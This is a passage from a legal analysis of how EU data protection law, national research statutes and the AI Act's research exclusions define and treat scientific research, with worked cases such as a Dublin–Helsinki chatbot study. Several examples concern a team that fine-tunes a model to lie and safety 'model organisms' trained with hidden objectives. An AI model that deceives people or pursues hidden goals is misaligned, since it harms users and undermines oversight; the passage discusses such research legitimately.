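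The Council's presidency restored the definition within two months. It explained its new text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) on 17 April, two days after the EDPB adopted its draft guidelines. Several national delegations had asked for a common definition, and the presidency wrote one based on their comments and the guidelines. In the same note, it dropped the Commission's separate rule on legitimate interests and AI, reasoning that data protection authorities already accepted legitimate interests as a legal ground and that the rule would add no legal certainty.

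The 22 June version in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) contains all six of the EDPB's ideas. Research must be autonomous and independent, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, generate new knowledge or complement existing knowledge, follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. An accompanying recital confirms that private companies may commission and carry out such research and that its results may serve commercial purposes. The recital also leaves the controller to substantiate the claim in each case and preserves the duty to adopt Article 89's safeguards.

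This text answers the objection about commercial AI development better than the Commission's did, because the company with the secret chatbot could hardly claim to produce transparent results. But it is also harder for researchers to satisfy, because a definition turns the EDPB's factors into requirements. Under the guidelines they are only indications, so a controller can miss one and still make its case. The statisticians at the sleep-app company, for example, could argue under the guidelines that their careful methods made up for a restriction on publishing, but under the June text they would first have to show that their work was autonomous and independent. The recital softens this a little because it treats the elements as matters of which "account can be taken".

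The Council did not adopt its position in June as planned. The Czech trade association AAVIT reports on its page *Digital Omnibus* that Germany and seven other member states asked for more time to assess the package. AAVIT and the European industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the delay, although their appeal concerned the whole package, not specifically the research definition. The member states did not agree until October.

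On 27 November Science Europe, which represents public research funders and research institutions, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate but called for a definition that recognises basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. It wants the law to define research by its activity and methods, whatever its expected contribution to innovation. A team that reproduces an earlier result has done useful science, but an authority could question whether it has generated new knowledge. The Council's phrase about complementing existing knowledge probably covers such a team, and a sentence in the recital could remove the doubt.

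### The amendments in Parliament

The Parliament's two lead negotiators on the proposal disagree about the definition. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, and Marina Kaljurand, of the Socialists and Democrats, left the Commission's text largely in place in their joint draft report of June 2026. They have since tabled opposing versions, Wyber reports. Salla's version follows the OECD's template for research and development. Kaljurand's confines research to autonomous work in the public interest and deletes the sentence that allows a commercial interest.

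Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* counts 22 amendments across four committees, including four that would delete the definition altogether. It finds broad agreement among the rest that commercial research can qualify. The dispute is more about how far research extends into product development. Recital 25 of the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on data sharing, already takes a narrow view, excluding research by a company that aims to develop, enhance or optimise products or services. An amendment from the Socialists and Democrats would instead require research processing to be "functionally separated" from commercial monetisation, tracking and profiling.

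Members also disagree about whether AI development can count as research. Some, including Groothuis and colleagues from the liberal Renew group, would state expressly that developing, training, testing and validating AI may count if the work meets the general conditions. Others would accept such work only before a product reaches the market, a boundary similar to the one in the AI Act. Members on the far left and the far right would exclude AI development entirely.

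A complete exclusion would be a poor way to deal with the chatbot company. Academics often have to train a model in order to study it, as in the deception project, so they would lose the research rules too. Functional separation would address the problem more directly, because it would let a company do research on its users' data but not use that data in its products and advertising. But authorities would have to inspect companies to check that the separation is real.

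Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* notes that the proposed package would define scientific research differently in the GDPR and in the revised Data Act, which governs data access and sharing. A university project could then count as research under one law but not the other.

As of early December 2026, none of these versions is law. White explains that the institutions can start negotiating only once the Parliament has agreed on its position. For now, a controller can use Recital 159 and the EDPB's six factors. It should record its reasoning under each factor and note that it used the consultation version of 15 April.

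### Defining the institution instead

EU copyright law defines research organisations but not scientific research itself. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market allows these organisations to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer for scientific research. A research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.

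Such a test is easier to apply than the six factors. A university can establish its status once and rely on it for years, whereas a GDPR controller has to assess every project. But the test doesn't measure the quality of the work. The sleep-app company would fail however rigorous its study was, and so would an independent researcher. The Wyber article quotes Axel Voss, a member of the European People's Party, who rejects this approach for the GDPR and wants research to be judged by its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge instead of by who does it.

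Copyright law also raises the question of what research is, because the organisation must still copy the works for scientific research. It arose in a German case about LAION, a non-profit that published a very large data set of image links and descriptions, which developers use to train AI models. A photographer sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures while compiling the data set. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION, holding that compiling a data set can be scientific research if the purpose is to gain knowledge from it later, much as the EDPB now accepts preparatory work. Wolters Kluwer expects the case to be considered by the Court of Justice, whose judgment may give the first authoritative account of scientific research in EU copyright law.

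Unlike the six factors, the copyright definition also excludes a body from being a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it can get preferential access to its results. The EDPB asks whether researchers are independent and whether they share their findings, but a project could meet both requirements and still give its sponsor the results months before anyone else.

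## How national laws have filled in Article 89

Whether a university may study people's health data without their consent depends partly on the country it works in. Articles 9(2)(j) and 89(2) of the GDPR let national laws relax its rules, while Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. The EDPB acknowledges that the GDPR does not "exhaustively harmonise" the requirements for research and sees a need for national law to complement them. Its draft guidelines do not cover those national laws, so a researcher who follows the guidelines may still break a rule that exists only in Ireland or Sweden.

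### Five national regimes

The table covers only the law named in each row. Other national laws, for example on medical research, may add requirements.

| Law | Who qualifies | Consent for sensitive data | Ethics review or research plan | Rights it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Federal Data Protection Act, section 27 | Companies and federal bodies; the states legislate for their own public bodies | Not if the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned | Neither | Access, correction, restriction, objection |
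| Austria: Research Organisation Act | Individuals, companies and institutions that do research, for profit or not | Not if the institution meets one of four conditions, such as pseudonymisation | Neither as a general rule | The same four, plus erasure and data portability |
| Finland: Data Protection Act | Any controller doing scientific research | No | A research plan, if the controller limits rights | Access, correction, restriction, objection |
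| Ireland: Health Research Regulations | Any controller doing health research | Yes, with exceptions | Ethics review | None (the parent Act deals with rights) |
| Sweden: Ethical Review Act | Authorities, individuals and companies responsible for research | Not as a general rule if the research only uses data | Ethics review, with exemptions from July 2027 | None |

The countries differ most on consent. In Germany, section 27 lets a controller use sensitive data for scientific or historical research without consent if the research requires it and the controller's interests "substantially outweigh" those of the people concerned. The controller makes this judgement itself. It must anonymise the data as soon as the research allows and store identifying details separately until then. If its interests do not clearly prevail, it can still ask for consent. The Bundestag's research service noted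 in 2020 that this consent must be explicit and specify the data and the purpose.

The rules also differ within Germany. A company in Munich follows section 27, but the state university there follows Bavaria's own data protection act, the *BayDSG*. Both laws require early anonymisation. The Bavarian act also prohibits any non-research use of data collected or stored for research.

Austria is the most permissive of the five. Section 2d of its Research Organisation Act lets scientific institutions process any personal data if they meet one of four conditions (RIS, the government's legal database, *Forschungsorganisationsgesetz* (1981), as it stood in December 2019). They can replace names with codes, pseudonymise the data, process them solely to anonymise or pseudonymise them, or keep names, addresses and photographs out of their publications. Read literally, the last condition would let staff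 work with fully identified records as long as the published paper named nobody. However, data minimisation under Article 89(1) still applies, and section 2d requires institutions to log every access to the data and announce online that they rely on the provision. It also provides that nobody may suffer a disadvantage because of the processing.

The Austrian definition of research is equally generous. According to JUSLINE's *§ 2b FOG*, an activity qualifies if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The list does not require independence, ethical standards or publication, so a company could meet the Austrian definition but fail the EDPB's six-factor test. If the EDPB is right that "scientific research" has a single meaning in EU law, that company cannot rely on the Austrian definition.

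Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Section 36(2)) (Health Research) Regulations 2018*, which apply only to health research, require a controller to have explicit consent as well as a legal ground. Consent is a safeguard here, so a university that relies on its public-interest task as its legal ground must still obtain it. People may consent to a whole area of health research instead of a single study. A research ethics committee must also approve the project, and it considers, among other things, whether the controller is qualified and independent of its funders.

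A controller that does not want to ask for consent can apply for a declaration from a committee appointed by the health minister. It must first carry out an impact assessment and obtain ethics approval, then show that the public interest in the research "significantly outweighs" the public interest in requiring consent. Unlike the German test, this one gives no weight to the controller's own interests, and is applied by the committee rather than the controller. The committee can attach conditions and revoke the declaration if the controller does not meet them.

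In Sweden the main requirement is ethics approval. Since 2008, researchers have needed it to use sensitive personal data even when participants consent, according to Uppsala University's *Permits and ethical review*. The body responsible for the research must obtain the approval. Under Riksdagen's *Lag (2003:460) om etikprövning av forskning som avser människor* (2003), that body can be an authority, an individual or a company.

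The Swedish parliament has now relaxed this rule. The amending act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2003:460) om etikprövning av forskning* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It exempts research that only uses data if the risk to people's health, safety and privacy is slight and the data fall into one of these groups:

- data that adults supply after consenting to the research;
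- data that are already public;
- data in court judgments, unless the court has ordered continued secrecy;
- data in other authorities' decisions that are exempt from secrecy.

The responsible body decides whether a project is exempt and must document its reasons. If in doubt, it can apply for voluntary review, but then it must wait for approval before starting. Anyone who deliberately does research without a required approval faces a fine or up to two years in prison, and anyone who does so through gross negligence can face up to six months. For AI researchers, the exemption for public data may matter most. A team could study public forum posts about illness or politics without ethics approval if the risk were slight. Research on private chat logs obtained from a company would need approval, because the users did not supply them for the research.

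The countries also limit people's rights in different ways. Germany lets a controller refuse access to data where providing it would take disproportionate effort, a ground not found in Article 89(2). Austria limits the right to data portability (to receive one's data in a reusable form), which Article 89(2) does not list for research. Finland allows limits "where necessary", without repeating the threshold of serious impairment. A controller that relies on the wider national wording risks a challenge under the GDPR.

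Finland and Austria treat impact assessments in nearly opposite ways. Finland's *Data Protection Act* (Ministry of Justice, 2018) lets a controller limit rights over sensitive data only if it carries out an impact assessment or follows a code of conduct that covers such limits. The controller must send a written assessment to the Data Protection Ombudsman before the processing starts. Austria annexed general assessments to its Act, and section 2k (also reproduced by JUSLINE) exempts scientific institutions from carrying out their own for any processing the general ones cover. This saves a small team a lot of work, but people writing an assessment for a whole country cannot anticipate what a particular data set might reveal.

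### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law after it left the EU and has since defined scientific research by statute. The definition covers "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. It has applied since 5 February 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences*. The UEA Law School points out that British law previously mentioned the concept only in a recital, which had no legal force.

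The UK definition is partly circular, since it leaves open what makes research scientific, but commercial motives and private funding do not disqualify a project. Unlike the Council's June text, it requires none of the EDPB's six factors. The company from the previous section that studies its users' sleep and can veto publication would probably have a better case in the UK than in the EU.

Much will depend on the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator. Hunton's *UK ICO launches consultation on new guidance* reports that the regulator has revised its criteria for scientific research in response to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. So even with a statutory definition, it still needs a list of signs that work counts as scientific research. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 86* (2025) also inserts a new chapter of research safeguards into the UK GDPR. These safeguards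 limit the harm that a loose definition can do, and the AI Act's exclusions have no equivalent.

### One study in Dublin and Helsinki

Suppose universities in Dublin and Helsinki want to know whether a companion chatbot makes users with depression more isolated. The company behind it offers each university the pseudonymised conversations of 4,000 users in its country (again an illustrative figure). The Irish regulations count research into the social factors that determine health as health research, so they probably cover the study.

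The Helsinki team can use all 4,000 users' conversations without asking for consent. Finnish law lifts the prohibition on using sensitive data for scientific research if the university takes suitable measures such as pseudonymisation, encryption and access controls. If the team also wants to refuse requests to see or correct the data, it needs a research plan and a designated person or group responsible for the study, and it must ensure that outsiders learn nothing about individual users. It sends its impact assessment to the Ombudsman for information only and does not have to wait for a permit. Finland has a separate law on medical research, but it probably would not cover a study of existing conversations that does not intervene in anyone's treatment. The Finnish government (2025) has proposed changes to that law, with new data rules planned for January 2027.

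The Dublin team needs ethics approval and explicit consent. If 30 per cent of the Irish users agree, it will have 1,200 people, compared with Helsinki's 4,000. Bias may be a more serious problem than the smaller sample, because the most isolated users may be the least likely to reply. An apparent difference between the two countries could then reflect only who replied.

Ireland's exceptions to its consent rule do not cover a chatbot company's logs. Irish Statute Book's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Section 36(2)) (Health Research) (Amendment) Regulations 2021* (2021) dropped the consent requirement for low-risk studies of existing patient records, but only if the controller obtained the data while providing health care and its own staff carry out the study. The Dublin team would have to apply for a declaration from the minister's committee.

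Even a declaration would not let the partners pool their data. An applicant must show that it will not disclose the data unless the law requires it or the person has explicitly consented. The Irish university therefore could not send its conversations to Helsinki without the users' explicit consent. If the Finnish conversations were sent to Dublin instead, the Irish university would be using them for health research and would need the Finnish users' consent, or a declaration that covered them.

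The easiest solution is for each university to analyse its own data with the same software and exchange only anonymous tables. The partners could not then run any analysis that needs individual records from both countries. They would also have to divide responsibility carefully, because two universities that jointly decide why and how to process data can both be controllers of all of it, including data that one of them never sees.

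The GDPR has no general rule on which country's additions govern a joint study. Finnish law applies to controllers established in Finland. Under section 3 of the Finnish Act, if a foreign law governs the processing and limits people's rights under Article 89(2), the controller must still adopt Finland's safeguards. A joint project could therefore get its exemption from another country's law and still need a research plan under Finnish law.

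### How researchers have fared

The European Commission's 2021 assessment of member states' rules on health data is the broadest study of these differences. It drew on a mapping of national law, workshops with experts and a survey of stakeholders about possible EU action. It found that countries rely on different legal grounds for health research, some on consent and others on legislation, and that these differences make cross-border work harder. The mapping is good evidence that the laws differ. The workshops and survey can show that people who work with health data consider this a problem, but they can't show how many studies it has prevented.

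Peloquin and colleagues argued in *Disruptive and avoidable* (2020) that the GDPR was obstructing the reuse of data and samples in biomedical research, and that regulators could remove much of the obstruction by interpreting the law differently. Their legal analysis can show how a rule obstructs research, but not how much. Some of the difficulties they describe, such as the treatment of coded data as personal, come from the GDPR itself and would remain even if every member state had the same research law.

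Ireland provides more direct evidence about a national rule. Kirwan, Mee and colleagues (2020), in *What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland*, set out a legal analysis presented in 2019 under the auspices of the Irish Academy of Medical Sciences. They welcomed both the GDPR and the Irish regulations but singled out explicit consent as a challenge for researchers. The academy represents the people who had to obtain that consent, so one would expect it to notice the burdens more than the benefits. But the government came to share some of its concerns. The Health Research Board's *Amendments to the Health Research Regulations* (2021) says the changes followed talks with stakeholders about "genuine and meaningful challenges" in applying the rules.

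Besides the exception for patient records, the amendments let hospital staff check records for suitable participants without consent, and let researchers postpone asking for consent when a patient who needs urgent care cannot give it. Ireland changed its consent rule within two and a half years, which is fairly strong evidence that the original rule was too strict for some ordinary studies, though it does not show that explicit consent is the wrong default for the rest.

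Wahlberg, Bülow and colleagues (2023) argue that Sweden's Ethical Review Act is so poorly suited to its purpose of protecting human dignity that it is often pure chance whether relevant research needs approval. The type of data is one of the main triggers for review. For instance, a survey that looks anonymous but records how identifiable people voted needs approval, while interviews about their debts may not, although most people would probably find the interviews more intrusive. The 2026 reform only partly addresses this. In its proposals, *En mer ändamålsenlig reglering av etikprövning av forskning som avser människor* (Regeringen, 2026), the government promised more appropriate review and more guidance from the supervisory body. The new exemptions are based on risk, but the type of data still determines whether the Act covers such a study in the first place.

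None of this work counts the studies that researchers abandoned, delayed or moved to another country, and nearly all of it concerns medicine. AI researchers who use chat logs face many of the same rules, but unlike cancer registries, they can sometimes switch to synthetic data. The evidence supports only the conclusion that national differences hinder joint projects and that strict consent rules can exclude studies that the same government later decides to allow.

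### The consequences for the AI Act

The GDPR and the AI Act are both regulations that apply directly in every member state. National research rules diverged under the GDPR because it allows member states to pass their own. Article 2 of the AI Act gives them no such power over research, so countries such as Ireland and Austria cannot narrow or widen its research exclusions. A proposal to import Article 89 into the AI Act should therefore treat the article's first two paragraphs separately. The safeguards in Article 89(1) could become common conditions in the Act. A power like that in Article 89(2) would let member states write up to 27 versions of the exemption, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of creating a single market for AI.

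National authorities may still apply a common text differently, however. They supervise most AI systems, while the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models. If a research team adds a chat window to its model, a national authority may have to decide whether the resulting system exists solely for scientific research, and an authority in another country could decide differently. Data protection authorities had the same problem with the term "scientific research", and had no common draft guidelines on it until almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply. In its comments on the EDPB's draft, a bioethics group at the University of Toulouse asked how the guidelines relate to the AI Act.

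Because the AI Act does not regulate the research it excludes from its scope, it arguably also leaves member states free to regulate that research, within the limits of the EU treaties and the Charter, and some already do. According to Uppsala University, the Swedish Act covers research that uses a method intended to affect participants psychologically. A team in Stockholm that tested a deceptive chatbot on volunteers would therefore need ethics approval even if the AI Act did not apply to its model, while a team in another member state might not. The defence that protects testers from the AI Act's ninth prohibition depends more explicitly on national law.

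National variation has some advantages. Ireland could correct its consent rule quickly because the change needed only a minister's signature, and other countries could watch the result. A mistake in the AI Act would bind all 27 member states until the Parliament and the Council agreed to change it. A sensible compromise would fix the definition and the core safeguards in the Act but let existing national ethics committees carry out any review. The Dublin and Helsinki example suggests that a review in one member state should also count in the others.

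## Deciding whether the AI Act's research exclusions apply

For the AI Act, researchers have two short paragraphs and a handful of recitals to consult, whereas for the GDPR's research rules they have draft guidelines, six factors and often a national statute. Article 2(6) of the AI Act depends on what a system is for, and Article 2(8) on how far its development has got. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* calls them the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption, respectively. A project needs to qualify for only one of them.

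### Does the Act impose a duty in the first place?

Many research projects need neither exclusion. A psychologist who uses a commercial chatbot to sort interview transcripts has not developed an AI system and so is not a provider. The psychologist may be a deployer, but deployers have substantial duties only for high-risk systems and a few other kinds.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to check whether their project falls into one of three regulated categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They set aside the transparency duties of Article 50, but a team that puts a chat window on its model should check those too, since some of them cover systems that interact with people. If a project falls into none of these categories, the team doesn't need to decide whether its work counts as research.

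### Did someone build the system only for science?

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", from the Act if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service. Each of these conditions disqualifies some projects from this exclusion.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) interprets "specifically developed" to mean that the developer made the system for research from the start. A general-purpose model usually fails this test because its developer trained it to do many things for many customers. Under Recital 25, a system that was not specifically developed for research remains subject to the Act even if people later use it for research.

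The deception team's model is harder to classify, because it started as someone else's general-purpose model. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the exclusion applies when a research system contains a model not built for research. Since Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", the system might qualify even if the model inside it does not. Pistillo notes that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

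The more generous reading seems preferable. Universities rarely train language models from scratch, so the strict reading would deny the exclusion to most academic work on them. The generous reading also leaves the original developer's duties intact, because the exclusion would cover only what the research team has built. A company could try to abuse this reading by putting a "research" interface on a commercial model, but the company would still have to meet the sole-purpose test.

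The phrase "put into service" limits what the team may do with the system. Wernick and Meding conclude that Article 2(6) covers use within the research institution and direct supply to a research collaborator, but not placing the system on the market, which may include publishing it. The drafting is also flawed because only systems can be put into service under the Act's definition, so a literal reading would exclude every model. Courts usually avoid a reading that leaves words without effect, so a model probably qualifies once a research team starts using it, whether alone or inside a system.

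Under the sole-purpose test, scientific research must be the only reason for both developing the system and using it. Wernick and Meding apply this particularly strictly and say that a system fails if people may use it for product-oriented research. If that means any system capable of such use, hardly any would pass. For example, a model made to lie for an experiment could also help a chatbot company test its filters.

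The developer's intention is a better guide to whether the exclusions apply. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A research team can therefore strengthen its case for exclusion by stating its research purpose in writing before it trains the model. Promising a corporate sponsor a copy for product testing would weaken that case. Wernick and Meding warn that researchers who work with companies may find it hard to foresee when the exclusions will stop applying to them.

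The words about output in Article 2(6) matter mainly for providers outside the EU. Under Article 2, the AI Act can apply to these providers if people in the Union use their systems' output. A laboratory in Toronto that sends a research system's predictions to colleagues in Vienna could therefore come under the Act. Article 2(6) prevents this if the system meets the sole-purpose test.

### Is the work still in the development phase?

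If Article 2(6) doesn't apply, Article 2(8) may. It covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The research need not be scientific, and the system may have any number of purposes. A company developing recruitment software can rely on this exclusion as readily as a university can.

Even specialists mix up Articles 2(6) and 2(8). *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes Article 2(8) as covering systems developed solely for research and development, but "solely" fits Article 2(6), and Article 2(8) contains nothing like it. A reader who followed this description might wrongly conclude that an ordinary product prototype comes under the Act from its first day.

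Pistillo distinguishes Article 2(8) from Article 2(6) by asking whether the research is about the system or uses it. Article 2(8) can cover training a model to lie, because that research is about the model. If the team then uses the finished model to study how people respond to lies, it needs to rely on Article 2(6).

It is less clear how much development Article 2(8) covers. Pistillo divides the usual process into planning and early experiments, pre-training (which produces the base model) and post-training, such as fine-tuning and safety training. The exclusion could cover all of these stages or only some. The word "any" supports the broad reading, and Article 2(8) does not distinguish between the stages.

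How long Article 2(8) applies depends partly on what the system is for. Software for scoring exams enters service when a school first uses it to score exams, so the developer can test it on old papers for months and stay within Article 2(8). The deception model is intended to be an object of experiments, so the team arguably puts it into service when it begins the first experiment. Article 2(8) can therefore stop applying sooner to a scientific instrument than to a commercial product. The team can then rely on Article 2(6) only if it meets the sole-purpose test.

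The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Scope and objectives* could mislead a laboratory about when the research exclusion ends. It describes the exempt activities as those that take place before release on the market, but does not mention in that sentence that first use inside an institution can also end the exclusion.

Here is how the two paragraphs would apply to four projects.

| Project | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
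|---|---|---|
| A university trains a small model from scratch to study how it stores facts, and keeps it in the laboratory | Applies | Applies until the first use |
| The deception team fine-tunes an open-weight model, adds a chat window and runs its own experiments | Applies if the system can qualify separately from the base model | Applies until the experiments begin |
| A start-up tests CV-sorting software on invented applications | Does not apply, because the software is a product | Applies until the start-up sells the software or a recruiter uses it |
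| An economist labels news articles with a commercial chatbot | Does not apply, because the company built the chatbot for general use | Does not apply, because the chatbot is already on the market |

The economist in the last row has no exclusion but probably has almost no duties either, for the same reason as the psychologist.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Some writers fear that companies will stretch the development phase. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists hypothetical tricks such as feeding live data into a simulated environment or splitting a model across several systems. An authority that suspected such a trick would have reason to interpret Article 2(8) narrowly.

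### Is it a general-purpose model?

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In principle, then, the duties for general-purpose AI models do not apply to such a model until it is placed on the market, however capable it is.

Commentators disagree about how the carve-out in Article 3(63) relates to Article 2. Wernick and Meding think that general-purpose models are probably covered only by their own exceptions, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to AI models without mentioning general-purpose ones. Pistillo applies Article 2 to them as well. Pistillo's view fits the text better, since a general-purpose AI model is an AI model. On that view, Article 3(63) mostly repeats Article 2(8), except that it mentions only placing a model on the market, not putting it into service.

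Recital 97 removes much of that difference. Under the recital, a general-purpose model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a university trains a general-purpose model and examines its internal workings on a computing cluster, the carve-out covers that work. But if the university then builds the model into an assistant for its staff, the recital treats the model as placed on the market, even though nobody outside the university can use it.

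The outcome is less certain if the university builds the assistant purely for a scientific experiment. Article 2(6) would exclude that system from the Act, so it would be odd if putting it into service still brought the model under the Act.

Recital 97 also describes the carve-out more narrowly than Article 3(63), covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Wernick and Meding ask how prototyping could be the sole purpose of a model with systemic risk. They treat this sentence of the recital as a special exception for those models, but the wording Pistillo quotes concerns the definition of all general-purpose models.

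Recital 109 is broader than Article 2(6). Under the recital, people who "develop or use models" for scientific research need not comply with the duties of general-purpose model providers. Under Article 2(6), the developer must have intended the model for research from the start. A scientist who adapts a commercial model for an experiment would satisfy the recital but might not satisfy the article.

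### Why a recital cannot widen an exclusion

If a recital conflicts with an article, the article prevails. Pistillo cites Court of Justice judgments from *Nilsson* (1998) to *Secab* (2026) for the rule that a recital cannot justify departing from the provisions of the law it introduces. A recital can still help a court interpret an unclear provision, as the Court recognised in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989). A scientist could therefore use Recital 109 to argue for a generous reading of an ambiguous word, but could not rely on it as a third research exclusion.

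This has little effect on most researchers. The duties discussed in Recital 109 fall on providers, so a scientist who only uses someone else's model doesn't have them. The rule matters for a team that changes a model so much that the team becomes the provider of a new one, and then releases it. Such a team might still cite the recital's principle that duties should be "commensurate and proportionate" to the type of provider, for example when arguing about how much documentation a university must produce.

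Providers can also benefit from the rule that a recital can neither create nor remove duties. Recital 97 treats building a model into an in-house system as placing the model on the market, but the definition of placing on the market does not mention this. A provider could therefore object that the recital creates no duty. Pistillo answers that the recital only explains what Article 3 means. That answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because few people would say that a model used only internally is on the market.

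### Is the research scientific or product-oriented?

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research" but defines neither. The distinction matters only for Article 2(6), because Article 2(8) covers both kinds of research. Product-oriented research loses its exclusion once the system enters service, while a purely scientific system can stay in use indefinitely without losing it.

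According to Wernick and Meding, commentators accept that even units within companies, such as Google Health, could sometimes fall under the scientific exclusion. The GDPR's broad concept of research, which includes technological development, would support the same conclusion. But it cannot simply replace the AI Act's concept, because Recital 25 treats some research and development as product-oriented, a distinction the GDPR does not make.

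Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, for help. REACH also separates scientific research from research aimed at products and processes, and exempts the scientific kind from some of its obligations. It defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research covers developing a product or further developing a substance. According to European Chemicals Agency guidance, this includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory.

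Pistillo derives two tests from this comparison, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would take place under controlled conditions on a laboratory scale, and would not aim to improve AI capabilities, products or the process of training them. The main examples come from safety research:

- A **model organism** is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. The deception team's model is one.
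- **Mechanistic interpretability** tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. In one project OpenAI trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal weights to zero, which made the remaining computations easier to follow.

Pistillo classes two kinds of work as product research: training methods that patch weaknesses in current AI systems, and ways to use computer chips more efficiently. This is awkward for safety work, because a team that demonstrates a flaw in a specially trained model is doing science, but may be doing product research when it develops a fix for a model on sale.

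The obvious objection to the scale test, which Pistillo also raises, is that science can be very large without being commercial. About 3,000 people signed the paper in which one of the teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The Human Brain Project was also huge. A size limit would count against such projects just as advanced AI systems might begin to support them. AI also has no obvious unit of scale equivalent to the tonne. Computing power measures how much work went into a model, but a small model can do harm and a large one can be kept safely on an isolated server.

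Purpose alone doesn't give a clear boundary either. A general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product, even if the researchers didn't intend it. Pistillo accepts that both tests leave the boundary unclear.

The requirement of controlled conditions is probably the most useful part of the comparison. The Chemicals Agency takes it to mean measures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance, such as restricting access to qualified staff. An AI laboratory could do much the same by limiting who can reach the model and where it runs. The Large Hadron Collider would pass this test despite its size. But the legislators wrote the condition into the REACH definition and left it out of Article 2(6), so a court could take controlled conditions as a sign that work is scientific but could hardly require them.

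Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, has published a summary of Pistillo's analysis. The analysis mainly concerns AI that companies use internally, where a narrow reading of the exclusion would bring more systems under the law. That reading would also affect universities, which have fewer lawyers.

### What does the Act expect of exempt researchers?

The AI Act attaches very few safeguards to its research exclusions. Its only counterpart to the safeguards in Article 89 of the GDPR is the last sentence of Recital 25, which says that research should follow ethical and professional standards and applicable Union law. Article 2(8) repeats the part about Union law, which researchers must already follow. The ethical standards appear only in the recital, so a team that ignored them would not breach the AI Act or automatically lose its exclusion.

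The sentence could still have some effect if a court used it to interpret "scientific research", much as the EDPB counts ethical standards among its six factors under the GDPR. The court might then find that a project with no regard for its participants was not scientific and could not use Article 2(6). But Recital 25 applies the standards to all research and development, including work on products, so they do not seem to be part of what makes research scientific.

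Wernick and Meding write that the recital states the standards "meekly". They are among the Act's sharper critics on behalf of researchers, but they accept that some models may be too dangerous to publish. They argue that legislators who want to control such work should add safeguards that suit research to the exclusions, instead of exposing scientists to duties designed for manufacturers.

### Does the project involve a prohibited practice?

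Mistakes about prohibited practices are the most expensive, since fines can reach €35 million. Article 5 prohibits placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but does not mention developing them. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, which Pistillo quotes, the Commission interprets "use" broadly, but only as use after a system has been placed on the market or put into service. Training a manipulative model in a laboratory is therefore not prohibited in itself, and Article 2(8) also excludes it from the Act.

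Once the team begins experiments, it may need to rely on Article 2(6). Wernick and Meding expect a narrow reading of that article for prohibited practices, because legislators put people's health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when they drafted the prohibitions. A team would have to show clearly that it had developed the system only for science.

Research on an existing system has less protection. A university that buys an emotion-recognition product to measure its errors cannot rely on Article 2(6), because it did not develop the product, or on Article 2(8), because the product is already on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that the university could be liable as a deployer, and that the Act leaves very little room for research on prohibited systems. It may be easier to build a new prohibited system for an experiment than to examine one that a company already sells.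 That is a poor result for a law meant to protect the public, because the public benefits when outsiders can study harmful products.

The prohibitions themselves reduce the problem somewhat, because many depend on the setting or the effect. The emotion-recognition prohibition concerns workplaces and educational institutions. The manipulation prohibition applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Studying the emotion-recognition product with actors in a studio would probably fall outside the prohibition, but studying it with students in a lecture hall might well fall within it, even if every student had agreed to take part.

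Wernick and Meding cite Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used 2008 set of face photographs, as an example of research that these rules could affect. The relevant prohibition covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. A team that only analyses an existing data set does not do this, but a team that wants to collect a similar set automatically today should take legal advice first.

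Only the newest prohibition, on intimate and child sexual abuse material, makes an allowance for testers. Someone testing for harmful manipulation has to rely on the general exclusions and the exact wording of Article 5.

### What guidance has the Commission given?

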